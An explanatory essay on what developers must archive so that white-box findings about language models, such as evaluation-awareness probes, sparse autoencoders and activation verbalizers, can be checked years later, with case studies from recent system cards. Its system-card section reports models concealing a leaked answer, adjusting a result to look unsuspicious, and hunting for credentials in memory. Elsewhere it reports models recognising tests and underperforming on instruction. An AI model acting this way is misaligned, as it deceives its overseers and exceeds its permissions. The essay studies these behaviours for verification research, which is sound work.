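# Archiving Model Internals So That Safety Claims Can Be Checked Years Later

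## What an outsider needs to check a claim about a model's internals

Training sets the billions of numbers that determine how a large language model behaves. Developers can examine the numbers inside a model as well as the text it produces, and some of their safety claims now rest on those numbers. For instance, a developer may report whether a model recognised a safety test as a test, regardless of what it wrote in its answer. A claim that rests on a model's internals and not only on its behaviour is a white-box finding. An outsider who wants to check such a finding five or ten years later depends on what the developer recorded and kept. No standard appears to have been written for this purpose, though archives in other sciences and the record-keeping rules for auditors and drug testers deal with similar problems.

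### A probe that reads "this is a test"

A model's weights are the numbers set by training, and they stay the same from one prompt to the next. Activations are the numbers the model computes from its weights while it processes a particular input. They differ for every prompt and are lost afterwards unless someone saves them. The model computes in layers, each of which transforms the activations of the layer before. At every layer, the model holds a long list of numbers for each token, which is a word or a piece of one. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes the weights as implementing an algorithm and the activations as its intermediate steps.

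A probe is a small classifier that detects one property from a model's activations, the numbers each layer computes for each token. Suppose a layer had only two activations per token, and they averaged (3, 1) over a set of prompts that look like tests and (1, 1) over a set of ordinary requests. The difference is (2, 0), which scaled to length one gives the direction (1, 0). This direction is the probe. A new prompt with activations (2.8, 5) scores 2.8 × 1 + 5 × 0 = 2.8. If the researcher has set the threshold at 2, the probe classifies the prompt as "test".

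In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) used probes to distinguish test prompts from deployment prompts in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 80 layers. They built one probe per layer from each of six sets of prompts, 480 probes in all, and scored each new prompt by averaging over its tokens. The probe they chose for further work reads layer 23. Its AUROC was 0.816, which means it correctly ranks a random test prompt against a random deployment prompt about 82% of the time (chance is 50%).

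Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't require someone to name the property first. It is a separately trained network that rewrites activations as a few active features from a large learned dictionary. People or other models then label the features. A finding that rests on an SAE therefore depends on both the model's weights and the SAE's.

### Why behaviour cannot settle the matter

Asking a model whether it recognises a test is a poor way to find out, because the question itself reveals the test, as Nguyen and colleagues point out. Watching without asking does not help much either. The white-box finding is about whether a well-behaved model recognised the test, and the transcript can be the same in both cases. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get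 only black-box access, which means they can send prompts and read outputs but cannot see activations or weights. With that access they can confirm or refute the behaviour, but they can hardly check a claim about the internal processes behind it.

Evidence from a model's internals can be ambiguous too. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tested ten probes on a model built to study test awareness that it does not put into words, and the best probe reached a median AUROC of only 0.661 across four benchmarks. A probe can also detect something that the model barely uses. Nguyen and colleagues told their model to underperform on questions about hazardous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 58.6% to 15.6%. Adding probe directions to its activations recovered less than 5% of the loss, while adding a prompt suffix that suggested real deployment recovered 83%.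 The probe shows only that two kinds of prompt produce distinguishable activations, so the archive needs separate evidence for any claim that the model acts on the difference.

### Provenance: what was made from what

Provenance is the record of what a result was made from, by which steps, by whom and when. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, published a general format for such records in W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013). It has three basic types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity. For the layer-23 probe, part of the record might read:

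```
used(extract, model-weights, -)
used(extract, prompt-pairs, -)
wasGeneratedBy(activations, extract, -)
used(fit, activations, -)
wasGeneratedBy(probe-layer-23, fit, -)
wasDerivedFrom(probe-layer-23, activations)
wasAssociatedWith(fit, researcher, fit-script)
```

Here *extract* and *fit* are activities, the researcher is an agent, and the rest are entities. The dashes mark where a time could go. W3C calls the script in the last line a plan, meaning the set of steps the agent meant to follow. The *PROV Model Primer* (W3C, 2013) describes a similar chain for a newspaper chart and the government dataset it was based on.

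Use and derivation are separate relations. In W3C's example, a painter mixes a paint but never puts it on the canvas, so the activity used the paint but the painting does not derive from it. The distinction matters for a researcher who builds 480 probes and reports one, because a record that lists only the reported probe's derivation omits the other 479.

Vonderhaar, Couder and colleagues (2026) applied the format to machine learning on a small scale in *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance*. They list what to save about data and models, including who carried out each preprocessing step and on what date, and they rebuilt a simple linear regression in Excel from the saved record alone. A spreadsheet is enough for the small classical models they worked with, but nobody can rebuild a model with 70 billion weights that way. Whatever fields it includes, a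 PROV record is also still someone's account of events. The documentation of prov, a software library for writing these records, stresses this and that two conflicting accounts can both be valid PROV.

### Four kinds of check

"Checking" a white-box finding can mean at least four things, and each needs different material.

| Check | What someone must have kept | Errors it can catch |
|---|---|---|
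| Integrity check: is this the file originally deposited? | The file, and a hash taken at deposit and held where the depositor cannot alter it | Corruption, later edits, mixed-up versions |
| Recomputation: do the same model, inputs and code give the same numbers? | Weights, exact prompts, code, settings, and a machine that can run them | Misreported numbers, undocumented steps |
| Re-analysis: does another method applied to the archived data agree? | Activations, or scores derived from them, with the label of each prompt | Conclusions that hang on one analyst's choices |
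| Replication: does the claim hold with new inputs or newly trained tools? | The exact claim, and access to the same model | Findings that belong to the prompts or the tool and not to the model |

The integrity check uses hashes. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, and changing a single character of the file changes the string. Comparing two strings takes seconds and requires no understanding of the files' contents. Even small changes to a file can matter. Noël (2026) reports in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* that corrupted line endings in the prompts, invisible on most screens, changed a result midway through the project. But hashes can't show whether two runs differ only in the last decimal place, so checking a recomputed result also requires an agreed tolerance.

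Recomputation is close to what the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) calls reproducibility. The committee asks researchers to share input data, code, parameters and details of the operating system, hardware and software libraries. It also asks them to keep the intermediate results of any non-deterministic step, which for a white-box finding is a reason to keep at least some activations. *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), from the research non-profit Center for Open Science, describes a project called SCORE, in which teams reran the analyses of 143 social-science papers. They got precisely the published result in 77% of cases where the original data and code were available, and in 11% where they had to rebuild the dataset from public sources. That gap is large enough to take seriously, even though social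 science is quite different from research on neural networks.

Published descriptions of probes leave out details that an outsider needs to reproduce the results. Noël tried to reproduce a published set of test-awareness scores and first had to work out three unstated conventions: which tokens to drop, how the file encoded line breaks, and whether to cut long prompts short. The scores for three of four models then matched the published ones to within 0.002. Noël also wrote twelve versions of the pipeline, all consistent with the published description. The choice of version explained 27.5% of the variation in the score, about ten times as much as the choice of model. The result can also depend on which token the activations are read from. For one of the six models in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a probe read at the last token of the prompt performed near chance in most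 layers, so the study also reported an average over all tokens.

Reproducing a published number does not show that the finding is correct, because rerunning code with an undetected bug gives the same wrong answer. Noël found a possible example in two released score files, whose layer and prompt axes are swapped relative to the other files. Scoring them reproduces the published figure only if the axes are left as stored. Noël takes no position on which orientation the original team intended.

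Re-analysis can go further, and it does not always need the weights. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) reported in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* that the probe signal grows with model size. Working from their released files, Noël subtracted the part of the score that comes from picking the best layer. The correlation fell only from 0.600 to 0.561, so the claim held up under this check. A stronger control would require running fifteen models of up to 70 billion parameters again, and it has not been done. Re-analysis did not support a second claim, by Archit Manek, that the layer where the signal peaks shifts with model size. Drawing a fresh sample of the same prompts typically moved the peak across a quarter of the layers, which is too much to establish a shift. Both teams had published their scores, directions and prompts. According to Noël,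 most work of this kind is released without them, so it cannot be checked this way.

An outsider trying to replicate a finding may need to run new prompts through the original model. Two published studies had disagreed about whether the correlation between probe score and model size was positive or negative. Noël wrote six ways of announcing a test and six ways of suggesting ordinary use, and put every combination around the same task text. Across four sizes of one model family, the correlation was positive under 21 of the 36 combinations and negative under 15, so changing the wording could produce either sign. No file from either study could have revealed this by itself. Noël could run the new prompts because the models' weights were public. Charnock and colleagues list stable access to the same model, even after newer versions have replaced it, among the conditions for independent replication.

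### When the record is authentic and the conclusion is wrong

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained a test-awareness probe on the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in the usual way, using benchmark questions and ordinary user requests. The probe flagged 98.8% of the benchmark questions as tests and none of the ordinary requests. Devbunova then had another model rewrite ordinary requests in benchmark formats, such as multiple-choice questions. The probe flagged 94.5% of these and missed every evaluation prompt phrased as casual conversation, because it had learned to detect layout. A new probe, trained on prompts that mixed format and purpose, wrongly flagged only 7.2% of the rewritten requests.

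If the work had stopped at the first probe, its archive could have been flawless. Devbunova recorded the layers, token position, numerical precision and random seed, and published the code and data. Every hash would match, and a rerun should give 98.8% again.

The layer-23 probe is open to a similar doubt. Nguyen and colleagues tested two simple explanations for its score, prompt length and the number of special characters, and neither came close to matching it (0.584 and 0.598). Noël later separated the test prompts from the deployment prompts in the same public set with a classifier based on the words they contain, which reached an AUROC of 0.993. A high score on that set is therefore weak evidence that a probe detects anything deeper than vocabulary. The result doesn't prove that the layer-23 probe relies on vocabulary, because the word classifier was trained on that set's labels and the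 probe was not. To discover this weakness in the evidence, a checker needs the prompts as readable text, not just hashes or a summary.

### What can disappear within ten years

Access to the model is the first thing an outsider loses. OpenAI is removing the August 7, 2025 version of GPT-5 from its API, the interface through which outside programs use its models, on December 11, 2026, sixteen months after that version's date. The company gives at least six months' notice for generally available models and may give as little as two weeks for previews. The weights may survive a shutdown, but OpenAI does not promise in its notice policy to keep them. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic commits to preserving the weights of every publicly released model, and of models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. This is a real step,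 but a checker would want it to cover more. The commitment does not mention probes, saved activations or code, and it seems not to cover snapshots from the middle of training. Preserving the weights also does not give outsiders access to them. Anthropic still offers Claude Opus 3 on request after retiring it in January 2026, but has not committed to doing the same for other models.

Prompts take little space to store, but people still lose them. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists November 30, 2026 as the shutdown date for the prompts that customers had saved on its platform and for its platform for running evaluations. Keeping the script that generated the prompts may not be enough. Nguyen and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write some of their prompts, and Devbunova used DeepSeek-V3 to rewrite prompts, so regenerating either set would require a second model that may itself have been retired.

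An outsider may also need tools that a company owns. The SAE features in the study by Nguyen and colleagues came from an API run by Goodfire, an interpretability company. The model's weights are public, but anyone repeating that part of the work needs Goodfire's service or its SAE weights. Code also becomes obsolete along with the software libraries and chips it was written for. Allison's (2019) slides on the National Academies report list obsolete digital artifacts and inadequate record keeping among the causes of failed reproduction.

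The staff who know what was tried also leave. Nguyen and colleagues report how many probes they built and how they chose among them, but in unpublished company work that number may exist only in someone's memory. Manek's released notebook contains two versions of the prompt format and no note of which one produced the published scores. For the smallest model, the published score was 0.211. A probe trained on scrambled labels, which should carry no information, averages 0.148 under one format and 0.206 under the other, so the published score is clearly above chance under the first format and barely above it under the second. In 2026 a checker can still ask the author which format was used, but years later that may not be possible.

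## White-box findings in Anthropic's 2026 system cards

Devbunova and Noël could challenge findings about open models because anyone can download those models' weights. For closed models, outsiders depend on what the developer chooses to publish. Anthropic has published many white-box findings in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models and describe how the company tested them. The *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview, dated April 7, 2026, has 32 pages on the model's internals. Anthropic had decided to give this model only to selected partners, for defending software against attack.

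### From paired texts to flagged transcripts

For part of this work, Anthropic trained an SAE on activations from a single layer about two thirds of the way through the model. The researchers then looked for features that matched concepts they had listed in advance, including deception, distress, awareness of being tested, and reward hacking (getting a high score in training without doing the task as intended). An automated pipeline built pairs of similar texts, only one of which contained the concept. For example, an agent in one text might notice that it is being tested, while an agent in the same situation in the other text does not. A feature that is active on the first text and inactive on the second across many pairs is a candidate for "awareness of being tested". The card includes neither the pairs nor the rule for picking features from them. The researchers also added features that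 had caught their attention in individual transcripts, so nobody could rebuild the final list from the rule alone.

Anthropic used these features to look for problems during post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They periodically sampled transcripts, recorded the highest value each feature reached in each one, and flagged the transcript if that value was in the 99th percentile relative to a calibration set. A pipeline built on Claude then sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and dropped the uninteresting ones, such as those where the model was only reading about deception or writing fiction about it. The pipeline filtered the rest for worrying behaviour, and people read the most concerning groups.

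With a calibration set of 1,000 transcripts, the percentile threshold for a feature would sit just below the ten highest values. If new transcripts resembled the calibration set, each feature would flag about 1% of them regardless of how often the model misbehaved, and 100 independent features would together flag about 63%. Anthropic does not disclose the number of features or the contents of the calibration set, so an outsider cannot tell how selective this step was. Much of the selection happened later, in the Claude pipeline, so checking whether the published cases are typical would also require the discarded groups.

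Some findings depend on when a feature became active. In one case from internal use, the model had instructions not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. An overly broad search query accidentally returned the answer. The model submitted it without disclosing how it got it, and widened the confidence interval so that the result would not look suspicious. Anthropic reports that no concerning features were active while the model wrote the query, but that features associated with cheating activated strongly once the answer appeared. The researchers concluded that the leak was accidental but the concealment was deliberate. To check this, an outsider would need the feature values for each token, because the highest value per transcript does not show the order of events.

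### Suppressing a feature to see what it does

Researchers can test whether an active feature influences a model's behaviour by steering, which means adding the feature's vector to the activations, or subtracting it, while the model runs. Anthropic tried this on a transcript in which a user had asked for a signed code change. The model lacked the credentials for signing and tried to extract them from the memory of a running program, while a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active. When Anthropic suppressed the feature, the model tended to stop looking for the credentials and continue the task by ordinary means.

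Suppressing the feature reduced the search, but so did amplifying it, because the model then more often stopped, described the task as unsafe and refused. The researchers think the feature represents both the risky action and its wrongness, and that the wrongness takes over at high strength. An archive that kept only the suppression run would make it look as if the feature simply drives the bad behaviour. A checker needs the results at every strength the researchers tried, and the prompt of the model that judged the outputs.

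To study test awareness, Anthropic used three vectors computed directly from paired prompts, much like the probe in the toy example of the previous section, rather than suppressing SAE features. One vector contrasted recognising a test with not recognising it, another contrasted monitored with unmonitored output, and the third contrasted an agent that behaves differently when observed with one that does not. The researchers subtracted each vector at every layer, at a strength of 0.1, where 1.0 equals the average size of the activations in the middle layer. This was roughly the highest strength that did not degrade the model's output. As a control, they used vectors from meaningless contrasts, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it.

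Anthropic then ran automated audits, in which another AI model invents a scenario and plays the user. Suppressing the test-awareness vectors made the model mention being tested less often and behave somewhat worse, with the largest change in its willingness to help with misuse. Deception scores rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10. Unlike a probe score, this experiment gives evidence about whether the model uses information about being tested, but nobody outside Anthropic can identify the model.

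### Which model the findings describe

The evaluations in the Mythos Preview card refer to the final snapshot by default, but the white-box section is an exception. Anthropic trained the SAE on "a model snapshot from post-training", without specifying which, and ran the analyses on "a variety of different early versions". The steering experiment on test awareness also used an early version, with a slightly different set of scenarios from the main audit. Anthropic warns that the behaviours it illustrates may not be representative of the final model, and reports that it has not seen the cover-ups in that model at all.

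The mismatch could also affect the numbers, because an SAE trained on one snapshot may reproduce the activations of another less accurately. The white-box section gives no reconstruction error for any snapshot, so the size of the problem is unknown. Anthropic found that the same feature often influenced behaviour differently at different stages of post-training. A steering result from March therefore might not hold for the weights released in April, even if both are called Mythos Preview. Anthropic has promised to preserve the released weights, but those alone would not be enough to recompute these findings.

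Smaller mix-ups between models also happen. The day after publication, Anthropic removed a quotation that it had attributed to Mythos Preview but that had come from Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model.

### Turning activations into sentences

Most of the card's figures on test awareness come from a different tool, a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes activations in text. A month after the card, Anthropic explained how it had trained the tool in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). An NLA has two parts, and both start as copies of the model under study. The activation verbalizer receives a single activation vector in place of a word in its prompt and writes a few paragraphs about it. The reconstructor receives only those paragraphs and tries to produce the original vector. Training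 rewards the verbalizer when the reconstruction is close to the original.

The team measures success as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

```
FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstructions)
          / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)
```

The activations (3, 1) and (1, 1) have a mean of (2, 1), and each lies at a squared distance of 1 from it. If their reconstructions have an average squared error of 0.3, the FVE is 0.7. Always guessing the mean would give an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction would give 1. The NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8, so the text leaves out a fair amount of what is in the activation.

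This objective does not require the text to be true, or even readable. To get readable text, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking about as it read a passage. They acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. It also adds another model to the provenance of every result. The verbalizer samples its words at random, so a second run on the same activation can produce a different text, and an archive would have to keep the texts themselves.

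### How often the model seemed to recognise a test

The best-known rates are for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that the explanations showed signs of test awareness on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. The rate was 16% in a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding, although the model never mentioned a test. It was below 1% in real claude.ai conversations from users who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data.

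These percentages depend heavily on a counting rule. For each transcript, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses, generated an explanation for each, and had another model grade the explanations. They counted the whole transcript as aware if at least one explanation was positive. If tokens were independent and all transcripts alike, a positive rate of 0.6% among tokens would produce a transcript rate of 26%. Neither assumption is realistic, but the calculation shows how much higher the transcript rate can be than the token rate. The team calls the rule arbitrary and does not claim that the rates are calibrated, so a rate of 20% does not mean that the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time.

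The comparison between conditions is more convincing. The rate rose when the researchers steered the model towards test awareness and fell when they steered it away. When they had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic, the rate stayed the same or dropped in all eleven, though several of the differences were within noise. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues flagged 2 of 50 internal transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and both turned out to be conversations about designing evaluations. The grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 explanations, which shows that it reads the explanations as people do, but not that the explanations are right.

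The verbalizer makes false claims about the text given to the model at what the team calls a substantial rate, and this rate did not fall with more training. Given a couplet about a rabbit and a carrot, it produced the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which is not in the prompt. Its claims about the general theme were more often correct than its claims about details, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true. These claims can be checked against the prompt, but a claim such as "the model suspects a test" cannot, and Anthropic says that the same problem could extend to claims about the model's reasoning. Because the verbalizer is a full language model, it could also infer things that the activation does not contain.

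Outsiders can test part of this, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code and the trained NLAs for several open models, though not the ones for Claude. Training an NLA takes a lot of computing power but is feasible. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, the main stage took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips. The team also reports that one of its own results did not appear to be replicable through the public API. In that toy experiment, Opus 4.6 gave even numbers when asked for odd ones, because its instructions mentioned a reward for even numbers. The effect depended on small details of the prompt and the computation.

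The rates in the Mythos Preview card are not comparable with those for Opus 4.6. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic applied the verbalizer to the colon after "Assistant", where the model's turn begins, and counted turns instead of transcripts. After removing conversations that openly mentioned evaluation, it found signs of test awareness, usually unspoken, in 7.6% of audit turns. Another 9.4% were ambiguous. In 465 transcripts of internal Claude Code use, seven of about 2,700 turns showed unspoken awareness. A probe for the same property was noisy and correlated only weakly with the verbalizer.

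### What the later cards changed

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations with the same weights, followed on June 9. The monitoring was broader, with probes running on every reinforcement-learning transcript for most of post-training instead of on occasional samples. A Claude-based investigator then examined suspicious transcripts, mainly with an NLA, for places where the activations seemed inconsistent with the model's stated reasoning. SAEs played a smaller part. The researchers tried and failed to use them to detect whether the model was thinking about how a grader would score it.

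This card also discloses more. Anthropic prints several of the prompts behind its vectors, including one full pair, in which the model is either "undergoing testing via a simulated conversation" or simply having a conversation. An outsider with an open model can reuse the pair. The company also describes its three measures of test awareness in some detail:

- For the probes, it takes the highest score among 300 tokens on each of three vectors and compares these with scores from real internal use.
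- For the NLA, it reports the share of those 300 tokens whose explanations suggest awareness, which avoids the any-of-50 rule.
- It also asks the model afterwards how likely the conversation was to be synthetic, and averages three answers.

Each measure separated tests from real use, but the measures correlated only weakly with one another across transcripts. They disagreed most on audits based on real coding sessions. The probes scored these audits much like real use, while the NLA and the follow-up question both indicated markedly higher awareness. Anthropic leaves open whether the measures capture different kinds of awareness or some are just noisy. Either way, a developer could honestly report that its audits look realistic to the model, or that they do not, depending on which measure it chose. A record of such a claim should therefore include the measures that gave the opposite result.

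The steering results also changed. At a tenth of the earlier strength, only one of the three vectors had a clear effect on both the model's mentions of testing and its behaviour. The scenarios and the auditing model were different too, so readers can't tell from the two cards whether the models themselves differ. For the work on graders, Anthropic used "another version of the model", which differs from the final Mythos 5 in ways that could significantly change the results.

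By September there was much less to check. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has four pages on internals. The investigator again used the NLA, but on transcripts that behavioural monitoring had already flagged as concerning. The section lists ten patterns and illustrates two of them. One of the ten is inventing a result while the model's activations appear to represent the result as invented. The section reports no rates or steering experiments. All the activations come from one early snapshot, which is simpler than the mixture in the April card.

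The cards also change after publication. On June 25, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of the Fable 5 card, which had described alignment risk as "low" instead of "very low", the wording in the detailed section. It also corrected its description of a benchmark, which had included a grading change not yet applied to the published runs. Anyone archiving a claim from a card needs to keep the dated version it came from.

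### What an outsider would need for one finding

The table lists what someone would want in order to check the Mythos Preview finding that 7.6% of audit turns showed test awareness, against roughly 0.3% of turns in internal use. "Undisclosed" means that neither the white-box section of the card nor the later NLA paper supplies the item. An evaluator with a separate access agreement might see more.

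| Object | Status | What a checker would use it for |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions of spoken and unspoken awareness | Published | Knowing what the claim is |
| Token position at which the verbalizer read activations | Published | Recomputation |
| Percentages for the audit, counts for internal use | Published | Checking the arithmetic |
| Excerpts from four flagged conversations | Published | Judging whether the examples are plausible |
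| NLA training code, and NLAs for open models | Published | Testing the method on another model |
| Mythos Preview, for sending prompts | Available to some evaluators | Repeating the audits, without internals |
| Names or hashes of the snapshots in the audits | Undisclosed | Knowing which model the claim is about |
| Weights of those snapshots | Undisclosed | Recomputation and replication |
| The verbalizer for Mythos Preview, and its exact layer | Undisclosed | Recomputation and replication |
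| All audit scenarios and transcripts | Undisclosed | Looking for cues that give the test away |
| The 465 transcripts of internal use | Undisclosed | Judging whether the comparison is fair |
| Activations at the chosen tokens | Undisclosed | Re-analysis with another tool |
| All verbalizer texts, with the grade for each turn | Undisclosed | Re-analysis of the grading |
| Prompts of the models that filtered and graded | Undisclosed | Recomputation |
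| Paired prompts behind the supporting probe | Undisclosed | Recomputation of the second measure |

With the published material, an outsider can confirm that seven out of 2,700 is 0.26%, which fits the reported "roughly 0.3%", and that the audit percentages add up to 100, but little else. The NLA paper includes a grading prompt for the study of Opus 4.6, but Anthropic does not say whether it used the same prompt here. The verbalizer texts and grades would probably be the most useful addition for their size, because others could then regrade the turns without access to the weights. Regrading would not test whether the texts describe the activations correctly.

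Only those who have the model can repeat the audits on it. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to several outside groups for testing, including government organisations, and says it gave evaluators different iterations of Mythos 5.1, with and without harmlessness training. According to Anthropic, when Fable 5's safeguards detect a sensitive topic in one of the company's apps, an Opus model answers instead. The app notifies the user, but a tester would still have to log which model answered each prompt.

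Ordinary benchmark scores can be hard to check too. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from an AI security centre at the Norwegian research organisation Simula, compares the Fable 5 card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It concludes that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, some of which depend on internal test frameworks, proprietary evaluation methods, very large computing budgets, or settings that the public API does not offer. Simula found similar practices at OpenAI and Google, and credits Anthropic with disclosing more than they do about comparisons with competitors and about test material in the training data. It also criticises Anthropic for dropping some details about that test material and for overstating how verifiable its results are.

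White-box findings should be even harder to reproduce than benchmark scores, which require only a model's answers. Even access to the answers can end abruptly. When Simula published its analysis, nobody could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 because Anthropic had shut them down worldwide to comply with an emergency US export-control directive.

### Reasons for withholding material

Anthropic says it did not release Mythos Preview generally because the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, an ability that attackers could use as well as defenders. It adds that its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets its rules on catastrophic risk, did not require this decision. The risk of misuse is presumably also a reason to withhold the weights, since anyone who had them could run the model without restrictions, but it is not obviously a reason to withhold a grading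 prompt or a table of grades.

Anthropic gives no reason in the white-box section for not publishing the SAE, the verbalizer or the transcripts, but some are easy to imagine. Transcripts of internal use contain employees' work, and in at least one the model was searching for credentials. Audit scenarios would lose their value if later models trained on them. Competitors might also learn from the tools. Anthropic blocks some of Fable 5's help with building frontier models to avoid speeding up developers with weaker safeguards, though it does not apply that argument to its interpretability tools. These concerns weigh against publishing the material on the web, but most would not rule out letting an evaluator inspect it under a confidentiality agreement.

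## Getting the same result twice: repeated inference and retrained autoencoders

An outsider who obtained every undisclosed item behind Anthropic's 7.6% figure could still fail to reproduce it exactly. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the same weights and prompts can produce slightly different activations on another machine, or on the same machine when it is busier. Interpretability tools are a larger problem, because retraining a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the same data, with only the random starting point changed, can produce a substantially different set of features.

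### Rounding and the order of addition

Language models commonly run in BF16, a 16-bit number format with a precision of two to three decimal digits. Between 1 and 2, neighbouring BF16 numbers are 1/128 apart, or about 0.0078. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, add the numbers 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in two different orders:

```
(0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1   →   0.0043 + 1   →   1.0078
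(0.0016 + 1) + 0.0027   →   1 + 0.0027   →   1
```

In the first line, the two small numbers add up to more than half a step, so the total rounds up. In the second, each is too small on its own to move the total away from 1. FP32, a 32-bit format, gives the same answer in both orders here, but its answer for 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 depends on the order.

A single activation can be the sum of thousands of terms. To save time, a graphics processor (GPU) divides the sum into pieces, adds up the pieces in parallel and then combines the subtotals. The small program that does this is called a kernel, and different kernels divide the sum differently. Software libraries choose a kernel to suit the GPU and the size of the matrices. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, searched for the fastest kernel settings for nine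 matrix sizes on three models of NVIDIA GPU. The search produced the same settings on all three GPUs for only three of the nine sizes. Repeating it on a single GPU produced different settings for one size.

The order of addition can also change with the batch size. Servers process several users' requests together, and a kernel that suits one request may be slow for 32, so the software may switch to another. The order also depends on the parallel layout. When a large model runs on several GPUs, each may compute only part of a sum, so changing the number of GPUs changes the subtotals. A change of order matters more at lower numerical precision, because a format with fewer digits rounds more at each step.

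Two GPUs can return different results for the same calculation, even a small one. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where the matrix units of an NVIDIA L40S return 0 and those of an NVIDIA A100 return 0.0020.

### A thousand runs of one prompt

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, attributes the variation to batch size, which changes with the load on the server and which users can neither see nor control. It argues that a common explanation, that GPU cores finish their work in an unpredictable order, is mostly wrong for language models. Repeating the same matrix multiplication on a GPU gives identical bits every time, and the computation that turns a prompt into the next token normally has no step that depends on which core finishes first.

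To measure the effect, the company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, an open-weight model. It set the temperature to 0, so the model always picks the most likely next token and should give the same answer every time. The answers, each 1,000 tokens long, included 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight gave it as "New York City".

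Thinking Machines Lab then replaced the kernels for the three operations that add up long sums with batch-invariant ones, which add in the same order however many requests share the batch. All 1,000 answers were now identical. The fix slows inference. In a separate test with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, a server took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests with the ordinary kernels, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with an improved one. The company had not tried hard to optimise the batch-invariant kernels. Others soon adopted the approach, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, built on these kernels.

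In the Feynman answers, two runs differ only by rounding before token 103. After they diverge, the model is processing different texts, and comparing activations token by token no longer makes sense. A checker should therefore feed the archived transcript back into the model instead of generating a new one. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) does this to verify the work of companies that run models for others. A single pass over the prompt and answer produces the activations at every position and is several times faster than generating the answer. Rounding differences remain, because processing many tokens at once uses different kernels from producing them one at a time, but they can no longer change the text.

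Replaying a transcript can't test every claim. If a developer reports the share of new conversations in which a model mentions being tested, a checker has to generate more conversations and compare the two shares statistically.

### From one GPU to another

Batch-invariant kernels give identical results only if the hardware and software versions stay the same, which is hard to ensure after ten years. Yuan and colleagues tested four models under 12 configurations, combining two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, the standard deviation of accuracy on mathematics contest problems across the configurations was 9.15 percentage points in BF16 and zero in FP32. Reasoning models write long solutions, so a changed token near the start can lead to a different final answer. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which isn't a reasoning model,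 the standard deviation was 1.92 points on the same problems.

Yuan and colleagues propose a compromise called LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits but does the arithmetic in 32. Cooper and colleagues tested it on three generations of NVIDIA GPU, using three small models and four benchmarks. Without any fix, between 31% and 100% of the problems in each benchmark produced different text on at least one pair of GPUs. With LayerCast, at most 0.51% did.

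They also examined why tokens flip. A model scores every candidate token, and its top choice can flip only if rounding differences exceed the gap between the two highest scores. Switching GPUs in BF16 typically changed that gap by 0.063. The gap was below 0.1 at about 1% of positions, and an answer has hundreds or thousands of positions. When rounding differences are small, the number of positions that can flip is roughly proportional to their size. Ten times more precision therefore gives about a tenth as many flips, and only exact agreement eliminates them.

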